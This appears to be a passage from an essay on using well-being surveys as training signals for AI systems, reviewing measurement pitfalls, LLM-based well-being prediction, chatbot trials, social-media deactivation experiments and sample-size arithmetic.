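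The same person's standards can also shift. Someone whose assistant encourages them to expect more from friends may rate the same friendships lower than before. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected something like this among users of their sycophantic chatbot. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the assistant itself causes the shift. Researchers can partially check for it by having people rate their earlier situation again from memory and comparing that with what they said at the time, though memory is also prone to error. A score that falls this way may still be accurate, because a person who now expects more and feels let down really is less satisfied, even if nothing else about the friendship has changed.

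Adaptation produces the same pattern in the data through a different process. After a new job or a move, people get used to their circumstances and the feeling itself fades, so a report that returns to its old level is accurate. Anderson and colleagues argue against optimising for momentary boosts because short-term gains may not last. Adaptation is another reason the date of the survey matters.

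The circumstances of the survey also affect the answers. If a developer first asks how much the assistant helped with a relationship, the user has that relationship in mind and may give it extra weight when judging life as a whole. Putting the general question first avoids this. Mood is harder to deal with, because an answer given at the end of a chat partly reflects how the chat felt, and that differs between versions of the assistant. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot lifted mood but not emotional health, so a life-satisfaction question asked straight after a chat might have shown an improvement that didn't exist. Sending the survey on a randomly chosen day separates it from the chat.

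Finally, many users never reply. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 600 are doing well and would answer 7.5 on average, while 400 are struggling and would answer 4.5. The true average is 6.3. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second reply, the developer gets 240 answers from users who are doing well and 80 from those who are struggling, with an average of 6.75. If a new version then annoys the struggling users and only 10% of them reply, the measured average rises to 7.07, although nobody's life has improved. Developers can give more weight to replies from the kinds of people who seldom answer, but only for characteristics they know about, and the struggling users who reply may not resemble those who don't.

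### The dispute over averages

All the calculations so far assume that going from 4 to 5 is the same improvement as going from 8 to 9. Some economists consider this assumption unjustified, because an answer of 7 shows only that the person feels better than at 6, not by how much.

Suppose three users of version A all answer 6, while three users of version B answer 4, 5 and 10. B has the higher average, 6.33 against 6. But perhaps the steps near the top of the scale represent smaller differences in feeling, and a 10 should count as only an 8. B's average then drops to 5.67, below A's, even though nobody has changed their answer. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) describes the general result, which it credits to Schröder and Yitzhaki and to Bond and Lang. Unless one group's answers are better across the whole range, some order-preserving relabelling of the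 scale can reverse the ranking of the averages.

More sophisticated statistics have the same problem. Economists often assume that people's answers reflect a continuous level of happiness that follows a bell curve, and estimate its average for each group. Bond and Lang showed that the ranking of these averages can also be reversed. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) explains that the ranking is reliable only when happiness is equally spread out in both groups. An assistant that helps many users but harms a few would widen the spread, so the ranking could be reversed in a case where a developer would particularly want to trust it.

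One reply is to compare medians. In the example, the middle user of A answers 6 and the middle user of B answers 5, and no relabelling that preserves the order can change which is higher. Both papers favour this solution, and the 2019 paper on misclassification adds that many published results stand if read as statements about medians. But the median has a serious drawback as a training objective. It doesn't change if the people at the bottom get worse, so an assistant trained to raise it would have no incentive to help them.

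*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) accepts that groups can't be ranked by their average happiness, but shows that ordinary regressions can still be informative about a weighted average of the effects that some cause has on happiness. Developers choosing between two versions of an AI system need to know this kind of effect, rather than how nations rank by happiness.

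The most practical reply is to test how people use scales. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) found in experiments that people depart only mildly from equal steps between scale points. It then recalculated more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for such departures. The signs of the estimates hardly ever changed, but statistical significance and the relative size of effects became unreliable. A June 2026 revision extends the analysis to over 40,000 estimates and again finds scale use only mildly uneven.

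I find this convincing about the direction of an effect, so I'll assume a developer can usually tell which of two versions did more good.

This evidence can't support finer comparisons, such as deciding that a 0.3-point gain for contented users outweighs a 0.2-point loss for miserable ones. A reward that averages the scores makes those comparisons automatically.

### Reading well-being from behaviour and text

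Surveys are slow and many people ignore them, so developers may prefer to infer well-being from data they already have. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025), Poh, Liao and colleagues at Google Research used candid smiles during ordinary phone use. People smiled slightly more intensely on days with more physical activity and more light. For chatbots, the obvious source is the conversation, from which a language model could estimate how the user is doing.

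Much of the testing so far has used survey profiles instead of conversations. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could guess people's life satisfaction from descriptions that included their income, health, work and beliefs. The descriptions covered 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' guesses missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to the survey. Some error is unavoidable because the survey answers are noisy. But if the answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, guessing the average for everyone would miss by roughly 1.7, so the weakest model added little or nothing.

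The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the users a developer would most want to find. They were also larger in poorer and less connected countries. The models gave too much weight to education and too little to perceived freedom, and they failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its guesses for that region improved, but its guesses for Latin America also changed.

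Those were small models, and newer ones have fixed only part of this. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people. All six reproduced the rise in satisfaction with income and the wider spread of answers among poorer people, but their guesses varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers. Sensible guesses should vary somewhat less. If a predictor can explain a third of the variance, its guesses should vary 42% less than the answers. But the narrowing still means that very unhappy people tend to get unremarkable scores. Guesses based on someone's income, age and beliefs also can't show whether three months of advice helped, because that profile will look the same either way.

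*Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) tested how well twelve models could predict people's scores on a well-being questionnaire from transcripts of one or two minutes of their speech. The speakers were 111 people in Scotland during the COVID-19 lockdown. The best statistically significant correlation between predictions and scores was 0.44, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variance. The abstract reports correlations of up to 0.8, but these exclude the recordings on which the models were most wrong, which can be identified only when the questionnaire scores are already known.

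*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a developer's situation. It used private Instagram messages donated by 80 American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, who also filled in eight questionnaires. Ten language models predicted the answers from the relevant month's messages. They had some success with things that show up in messages, and their predictions correlated with the adolescents' answers at 0.27 for bad experiences with peers, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.38 for talk about mental health. For the other five questionnaires, including those on social support and belonging, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06.

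The models often inferred from a friend's kind message that the adolescent felt supported. Giving them messages more relevant to the question improved most predictions but made those for social support worse. Accuracy figures can hide this kind of failure. On belonging, the predictions were about 75% "close" to the true scores, yet they fell in the correct quarter of the scale only 24% to 32% of the time. A model that gives everyone a middling score will rarely be far off, but its scores won't show who is lonely.

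The sample was small and unusual. The messages had to stay on secure computers, so the researchers could use only models that run locally. Stronger models might do better, and people may tell a chatbot things they don't tell their friends. But Ding and colleagues argue that part of the limit comes from the messages, because a record of what others did for someone doesn't show how that person felt about it.

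Higher figures in this field need closer scrutiny. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (Soni, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.63 when predicting well-being scores from social media posts, but those scores came from annotators who had read the posts, not from the 30 people who wrote them. A model can match the annotators' scores and still repeat their errors about how the writers were doing.

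Text may be more useful alongside a survey than in place of one. *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items Using the Information-Determined Scoring (IDS) Framework* (2025) combines people's ratings with scores derived from their written answers to measure depression. Clinicians already assess depression with both questionnaires and open-ended interviews. A developer could similarly follow the 0–10 question with a request to explain the number. The user's own rating would remain the basis of the score, and the explanation might show whether a 5 meant a bad week or a bad year.

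## How much can an AI system change measured well-being?

Studies so far have found that AI systems change well-being by an average of well under 1 point on a 0–10 scale, so a developer can detect the effects only in data from many users. Training on well-being also requires that different versions of a system have different effects, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn from the survey scores.

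Most trials compare a system with nothing, whereas a training run compares one version with another. Two versions can both be better than nothing and equally good, so the comparison group matters as much as the size of the effect. Effects here are given in standard deviations (SD). If answers to the life-satisfaction question have an SD of 2 points, as in the earlier examples, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points.

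### Apps built to help

Flourish is a phone app with a chatbot called Sunnie. The chatbot asks users how they feel, talks it over with them and suggests an exercise, such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested the app on 486 students at three American colleges in autumn 2024. The researchers randomly assigned students either to get the app, with a request to use it at least two days a week, or to join a waiting list. Everyone filled in surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

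The clearest effect was on positive mood, a 0–36 score based on nine adjectives such as "relaxed" and "cheerful". Students with the app scored 0.23 SD higher than the waiting list at week four and 0.33 SD higher at week six. The week-six figure is slightly inflated because the app group started 0.45 points ahead. Subtracting that lead leaves a difference of 1.72 points, or about 0.26 SD. Most of that difference arose because the waiting list's average fell by 1.27 points as the term went on, while the app group's average rose by 0.45.

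Calculated the same way, the improvements in loneliness, belonging and flourishing (a scale that includes purpose and relationships) were roughly 0.15 to 0.19 SD. Negative mood, depression, anxiety and stress showed no clear change. The trial tested over a dozen outcomes, and most of the significant results only narrowly passed the usual threshold, so some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance.

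A waiting list is also a weak control. Students who receive a new well-being app can guess what the researchers hope to find, and these expectations may explain part of the effect, as the paper acknowledges. Two of its authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The design also cannot separate the effect of Sunnie's replies from that of the exercises, badges and reminders that came with them. Training the language model would change only some of these features.

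Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, was for people with more serious problems. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Users received daily prompts for four weeks and could continue without prompts for another four. For all three conditions, symptoms had fallen significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks.

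Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users of the chatbot Therabot who had depression. That figure compares users with their own starting point, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment. Therabot's effect is the difference between its users' improvement and that of people on the waiting list.

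### General and companion chatbots

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used a more demanding comparison. They paid 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle, so both groups had a new daily activity and the same reasons to keep it up. Among the 155 people who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. But with about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as Flourish's.

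The trial also shows a problem with asking users whether a product has helped them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to report that it had helped their relationships and social life, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but they did not score detectably higher on the social health questionnaire. A developer who asked users how an assistant had affected their relationships might mostly be measuring how human it seemed to them.

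In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across these conditions, but the researchers detected no significant effects on loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

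If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each mode, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 SD between two modes. Smaller differences remain possible, though Kirk and colleagues' larger trial of warm and cold chatbots narrows the range. Versions may differ more on narrower measures, such as the satisfaction with social contact that Ibrahim and colleagues studied. But for general well-being, a developer comparing two ordinary versions of an assistant will probably find a difference close to zero.

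### Heavy users

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were given. Guingrich and Graziano, discussing an earlier version of the paper, describe these associations as small. The researchers randomised the version but not the amount of use, so the trial can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. For example, someone whose relationship ends in week two has more reason to open the chatbot, and will probably be lonelier in week four regardless of how it replies.

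A study of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, found a correlation in the opposite direction. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks, with no comparison group. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a 0–10 scale (0.20 SD). Sleep quality, satisfaction with relationships and the number of days people left home rose by 0.14 to 0.26 SD.

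People who used Ash more ended up slightly better off than others with the same starting score. Ten extra days of use were associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction. Days, sessions or minutes of use explained 0.58% to 1.15% of the variation in functioning that starting scores left unexplained, depending on the measures used. The number of messages explained even less. The highest figure in the study, 2.15%, was for users' sense that they and Ash were working towards agreed goals, which is closer to an opinion of the product than to well-being.

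None of this shows that Ash helped. The study included only people who answered the week-four survey inside the app, so it probably missed many who had stopped using Ash because it didn't help them. Low starting scores also tend to rise on their own, which could explain the whole increase. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite an international average life satisfaction of 6.7, which is 1.74 points above where Ash users started. If the users were ordinary people going through a difficult time, and the question has a reliability of 0.7, their next answers should average 6.7 − 0.7 × 1.74, or about 5.5, which is close to the actual average of 5.46.

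People with long-standing problems would recover less on their own, so the calculation doesn't prove that Ash did nothing. Van Swearingen and colleagues name natural recovery and this statistical rebound as possible explanations. Two of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the lead author received a stipend from the company.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

For recommender systems, the most precise estimates come from experiments that pay people to stop using them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered a random 27% $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the groups differed by five weeks of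 absence. After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Averaged across the two platforms and the three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with the average of 0.27 SD that an analysis of 419 trials found for psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that average effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

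Phone tracking showed that people spent about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The experiments therefore compared these platforms with what people would otherwise do on their phones, and the platforms were slightly worse.

That is not an upper limit on what a better ranking could achieve. Suppose some posts lower a user's mood by 0.15 SD in total, while others raise it by 0.09 SD. Leaving the platform would improve the user's mood by 0.06 SD, but removing only the harmful posts would improve it by 0.15 SD. An average effect close to zero can come from large effects that cancel out, which is when a well-being reward would be most useful.

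Allcott and colleagues also analyzed their data with standard correlational methods, as researchers would have done without an experiment. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, which is a good reason to give little weight to the correlations with heavy use of ChatGPT and Ash.

| System | Participants | Comparison | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | 486 students | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive mood +0.33 SD, or about +0.26 SD allowing for starting scores |
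| Therabot | 210 adults with or at risk of a disorder | Waiting list | 8 weeks, the first 4 with prompts | Symptoms fell significantly more than on the waiting list |
| Replika | 183 adults, of whom 155 finished | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| ChatGPT | 981 people | Other modes and topics | 4 weeks | No significant differences between versions |
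| Ash | 1,284 new users | None | 4 weeks | Life satisfaction +0.20 SD from start to finish, cause unknown |
| Leaving Facebook | 19,857 users | Leaving for one week | 6 weeks | Emotional state +0.060 SD |
| Leaving Instagram | 15,585 users | Leaving for one week | 6 weeks | Emotional state +0.041 SD, not significant after adjustment |

Chatbots showed clear benefits only in the two trials that compared them with waiting lists. Those were also the trials of products built to improve mental health, so the table can't show whether purpose-built systems work better or just had an easier comparison. A trial comparing Flourish with word games would help answer that.

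### From patients to ordinary users

Therabot's results probably overstate what an assistant could do for its average user. A person with few symptoms of depression has little room to improve on a depression scale. The students who used Flourish had not been selected for any disorder, and they showed no clear change on their depression scale. Therabot's users had also volunteered for a treatment trial. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent over six hours with it, on problems they wanted to solve. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe and a cover letter gives it far fewer chances to affect their life.

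Some evidence suggests that people who are worse off do not benefit more. The Flourish trial found no significant differences in benefit by students' initial mental health, and the deactivation experiments found none between people who started in a better or worse emotional state. However, these comparisons cover the normal range of moods, and few participants may have been as unwell as Therabot's users.

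A large benefit to distressed users could barely change the average across all of a developer's users. Suppose one user in twenty is distressed and gains 0.6 SD from a new version, while nobody else changes. The average gain is 0.03 SD, half the effect of leaving Facebook. The developer could look at distressed users separately, but would have to identify them from a survey taken before they received the new version, because selecting them by later scores would mix users the version failed to help with users it never had a chance to help.

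### How long the effects last

None of these studies measured well-being three months after people began using the system, as the reward in the earlier example would. In the Flourish trial, the gap in positive mood, adjusted for starting scores, grew from 0.7 points at week two to 1.2 at week four and 1.7 at week six, when the study ended. It may have kept growing after that, or faded as students lost interest. The share who opened the app at least once in a fortnight had already fallen from 96% to 76%.

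Therabot's users were still better off than people on the waiting list at eight weeks, but they also still had access to the chatbot. This is evidence that the benefit continues while people can use it, not that it lasts after they stop. An assistant that teaches someone to handle worry would leave them better off after they stop using it, while one that soothes them every evening would help only as long as they kept using it. A survey of current users can't distinguish between the two, so a developer who wants to reward the first kind of help would also need to survey people who have left.

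Some effects disappear within weeks even while people keep using the system. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. Luettgau and colleagues found a similarly short-lived difference after a single conversation. Training on a survey sent the next day could therefore reward an assistant for a change that is gone within a month.

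### What an average can hide

A version of an AI system can raise average well-being while seriously harming some users. If 950 out of 1,000 users gain 0.1 SD and 50 lose a full SD, the average still rises by 0.045 SD, about as much as when people left Instagram. If the system is trained on the average, this would count as an improvement.

Looking at groups separately can reveal some of this. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, nearly three times the overall effect, while the estimates for men and older women were less than half as large and not significant. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Looking at groups separately also works only when the people at risk share a characteristic that the developer has recorded.

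Another check is whether scores become more spread out, since harm to a few people would usually move their scores away from the rest. In the Flourish trial, the standard deviation of positive mood fell from 6.90 to 6.21 among students with the app and rose from 6.58 to 6.98 among those on the waiting list. That is mildly reassuring, but about 26% of the app group did not answer the final survey, and students who were doing badly may have been among them. The most direct method is to count the people who got much worse, as Luettgau and colleagues did, but to add a comparison group that had no AI.

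The Therabot trial shows how rare events can matter without affecting the average. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as ones giving medical advice. The results therefore describe a chatbot supervised by staff. An assistant with millions of users would have many more such incidents and far less supervision, and a person who comes to serious harm may never answer the survey.

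## Can a change in well-being be traced to one AI system?

Developers should reward an assistant only for changes that it caused. A rise or fall in a user's well-being score doesn't show that the assistant caused it, because jobs, health and relationships also affect scores, and people who choose a particular AI system differ from people who don't.

### What counts as an effect

The effect of an AI system on someone is the difference between how well their life goes with it and how well the same life would have gone without it. For a user u at time T,

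effect on u = W₁(u, T) − W₀(u, T)

where W₁ is the user's well-being with the system and W₀ is their well-being without it. Suppose the user who keeps asking about a partner scores 7 after three months. If they would have scored 6.5 without the assistant, it helped by half a point. If they would have scored 7.5, it cost them half a point. Their score at the start can't settle this, because three months without the assistant would also have changed it. The user lives through only one version of those months, so nobody can measure the effect on that user directly, however good the survey.

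Researchers can still estimate an average. The table gives both outcomes for four imaginary people.

| Person | With the system | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Chloe | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.25 | +0.25 |

The average effect is the difference between the two averages, 6.5 − 6.25, and those averages can come from different people. If a coin toss decides who gets the system, and the trial includes thousands of people like these four, those who get it will average close to 6.5 and the rest close to 6.25. The researchers can then estimate the average effect of +0.25, but they can't fill in the last column, so they won't learn that the system harmed Ben. The same reasoning applies when W₀ stands for life with the current version of an assistant and W₁ for life with a new one.

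Without the coin toss, people choose for themselves, and the gap between users and non-users has two parts:

observed gap = effect on the users + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose lonely people download a companion app, and it raises their average well-being from 5.0 to 5.3, while everyone else averages 6.0. In a survey, users would score 0.7 points lower than non-users, so the app would look harmful even though it helped.

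### Lonely people and companion chatbots

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, invented partners and other personas. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it. These users reported lower well-being than the rest (coefficient −0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25), and the gap was wider among those who used the platform intensively or confided in it more.

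Companion chatbots may deepen loneliness if people get used to turning to them instead of to friends. But unhappy people may also be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to use it heavily. Zhang and colleagues describe both possibilities and state that their survey can't establish causality. Their finding that people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship fits the second possibility. In a model that adjusts for the number of confidants, the coefficient shrinks to −0.22, although that model also leaves out how intensively people used the platform. Researchers can't adjust for things they didn't ask about, such as a bereavement. The headline of Stanford HAI's news item, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), includes only the first possibility.

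Following people over time helps somewhat, since a cause has to come before its effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later. The apparent direction of cause therefore depended partly on the questionnaire. Even when one change clearly comes first, it may not cause the other, since a breakup can lead first to more chatbot use and then to loneliness.

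*Living with AI Companions*, by much of the same Stanford team, followed 1,182 Character.AI users for about a year. People who were using chatbots intensively at the end of the year, using them for companionship, or confiding in them had lower well-being than their answers in the first survey would predict. But chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, only an indirect one through use at the end. People reported that later use in the same survey as their well-being, so the link could mean that chatbots made them unhappy or that they turned to chatbots after a bad few months. When the researchers simulated use during the year by blending answers from the two surveys, the link stayed negative but weakened as they gave the first survey more weight.

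The correlation between intensity of use and well-being can change direction from one analysis to another. In the survey of 1,131 users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being among people with the same main purpose. In the year-long study, which used the same intensity scale but a different statistical model, more intensive use was associated with lower well-being. A developer who trained on such correlations could reward or penalise the same behaviour depending on the analysis.

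### Who leaves

Only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey, mainly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site that had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being than the full group and had used chatbots less intensively. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 on a seven-point scale among all 1,182 people at the start, and 4.41 among the 439 at the end. Some of that 0.58-point fall probably reflects who came back, so comparing the two averages could overstate the effect of a year of AI companionship.

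Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers recorded their use as zero. If some of them stopped because they had met someone, the data would show zero use alongside higher well-being, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. The results were similar when the researchers excluded these 108 people, which is somewhat reassuring, but the data still included people who had only cut down for the same reason.

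To correct for the people who never answered again, the researchers used a method named after the economist James Heckman. A first model uses the original survey to predict how likely each person was to return. Someone who returned despite a low predicted chance probably had some unmeasured reason, such as being unusually conscientious. The method therefore gives each participant a number that is larger the less likely they were to return. A second model, which predicts well-being, includes that number to account for unmeasured traits that affect both returning and well-being.

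The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on well-being are related in a particular mathematical form, usually a joint bell curve. It also works poorly without a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate connection to their well-being. The best candidate was the number of tasks participants had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. But people who complete many paid surveys may be short of money or stuck at home, which would connect that number to their well-being. According to the paper, the correction can't remove bias from unobserved factors. Even a perfect correction would account only for who answered, not for why some people kept using chatbots and others stopped.

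### Five days of personal advice

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead even when nearly everyone stays in the study. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model with no personal information, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

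Participants felt closer to the personalised models with each session, by roughly 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last. They also came to see the models as more competent and more useful. Ratings of the model without personal information rose at about the same rate. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.16 for that model, 4.18 for the one with memory and 4.22 for the one with a profile, differences well within what chance could produce. Without this comparison, a company that launched a personalised assistant and tracked only its ratings for a week would probably credit the personalisation for the rise.

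Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated use drove these changes more than personalisation did. That is plausible, but every group talked to an AI, so the conclusion rests on comparing participants before and after. The topic also changed from day to day, and participants became used to the questions. Separating the effect of repeated use from these other influences would require a group that spent the same time on something other than talking to an AI.

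Versions did differ in a few ways. After the first session, people with the memory model were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the plain model. The memory model had nothing to remember yet, but it already had instructions on how to personalise its replies, and the researchers suspect that these caused the difference. Random assignment traces an effect to all the differences between two versions taken together, so the cause may not be the feature the developer had in mind. After five days, people whose model had a profile of them were also more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people with the plain model. Most of the other outcomes were opinions of the chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence on whether personalisation makes lives better.

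About 10% of the people who started the trial dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups. Companies can run comparisons like this all the time by giving a new version to a random share of users. Most such tests are short, though, and a single update may change well-being too little to detect. A long-run holdout keeps a small random group on an old version, for example for a year, while everyone else receives each update. If twelve monthly updates each add 0.01 SD, a test of any one update is unlikely to detect its effect, but the holdout would show the total gain of 0.12 SD, though not which updates had helped.

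### Asking people to talk to AI

Researchers can randomly ask people to confide in a chatbot, but they can't control who does. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of whom received the request, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

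People in that half became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did, which strengthens the case that ratings can be misleading about well-being.

Some people ignore a request like this, and some in the control group talk to AI anyway. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, therefore lists frequency of AI use as the "first stage" of the analysis. Suppose the request raises the share of people who have daily personal conversations with AI from 10% to 50% and lowers average life satisfaction by 0.04 SD. The request changed what 40% of the group did, so the effect on those people is a drop of 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 SD. This calculation applies to people whom a request can persuade,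 who may differ from those who already talk to chatbots every night.

It also assumes that the request affects well-being only by changing AI use. This is doubtful, because a daily instruction to talk about one's personal life may make people dwell on their problems, with or without a chatbot. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations might prolong rumination, but a diary could do the same. A control group with a daily diary, like the one in the UBC trial, would help separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of dwelling on problems. Because participants chose their own tools, the result concerns AI conversations in general. A developer who wanted to learn about one product could prompt a random half of its users to try a particular feature.

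### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Withdrawal trials take a system away from people who already use it. Trials that introduce people to AI get harder to run as non-users become rare, and four weeks of use can't reproduce habits that took years to form. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They grouped participants by how heavily and for how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day.

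A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The control group also agreed to a break, lasting one day, which should have reduced differences in what the two groups expected from it, although participants still knew which group they were in.

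Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for longer (14 days). That group also reported more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD), but no detectable change in time spent working. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The 14-day group reported still using AI less, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

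Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces human contact even when people use it for practical tasks. Without ChatGPT, someone may call a relative for a recipe or talk to a colleague for ideas. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 18.8% of the answers described seeking more interaction, and 7.7% specifically mentioned asking people for something they would have asked an AI for. But 42.3% reported little or no change.

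Other results support this explanation less clearly. People who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. But nobody randomised how much they socialised, so falling loneliness may instead have made company more appealing. The heaviest daily users didn't gain most from a break, as they should have if AI were displacing conversations. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, which Zhao and colleagues think may be because AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over the years.

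There was no significant improvement in emotional state or overall psychological well-being. A developer who used either measure as the reward would have detected no effect, while one who used loneliness would have found that the product did slight harm. The loneliness result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and small trials that detect a small effect tend to overestimate it.

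Uneven dropout is a further weakness. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, while the one-day control group could earn $5.71, and 85.9% of the first group finished compared with 74.3% of the second. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but not after different people have left. If the control group had finished at the same rate, the extra people would have made up about 13.5% of its finishers. By a rough calculation, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.74 SD more than that of the controls who stayed to eliminate the whole difference between the groups. That seems unlikely, and the researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data for dropout, but a gap half that size would halve the effect.

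The French trial added AI conversations and found more loneliness, while this one removed AI assistants and found less. The two trials have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes both more believable. Neither trial traces the effect to one company's system. If the extension had blocked only ChatGPT, many participants would presumably have switched to Claude or Gemini, and the trial would have measured how ChatGPT differs from its competitors.

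### How many people a trial needs

Effects of around 0.1 SD already require large trials, and smaller effects quickly become impractical. With n people in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as the typical chance difference. If d is the effect in SD, then

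n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 SD | Flourish's effect on positive mood | 230 |
| 0.12 SD | Twelve updates of 0.01 SD each | 1,090 |
| 0.1 SD | A general effect of this size | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD | Leaving Facebook | 4,400 |
| 0.01 SD | One small update | 157,000 |
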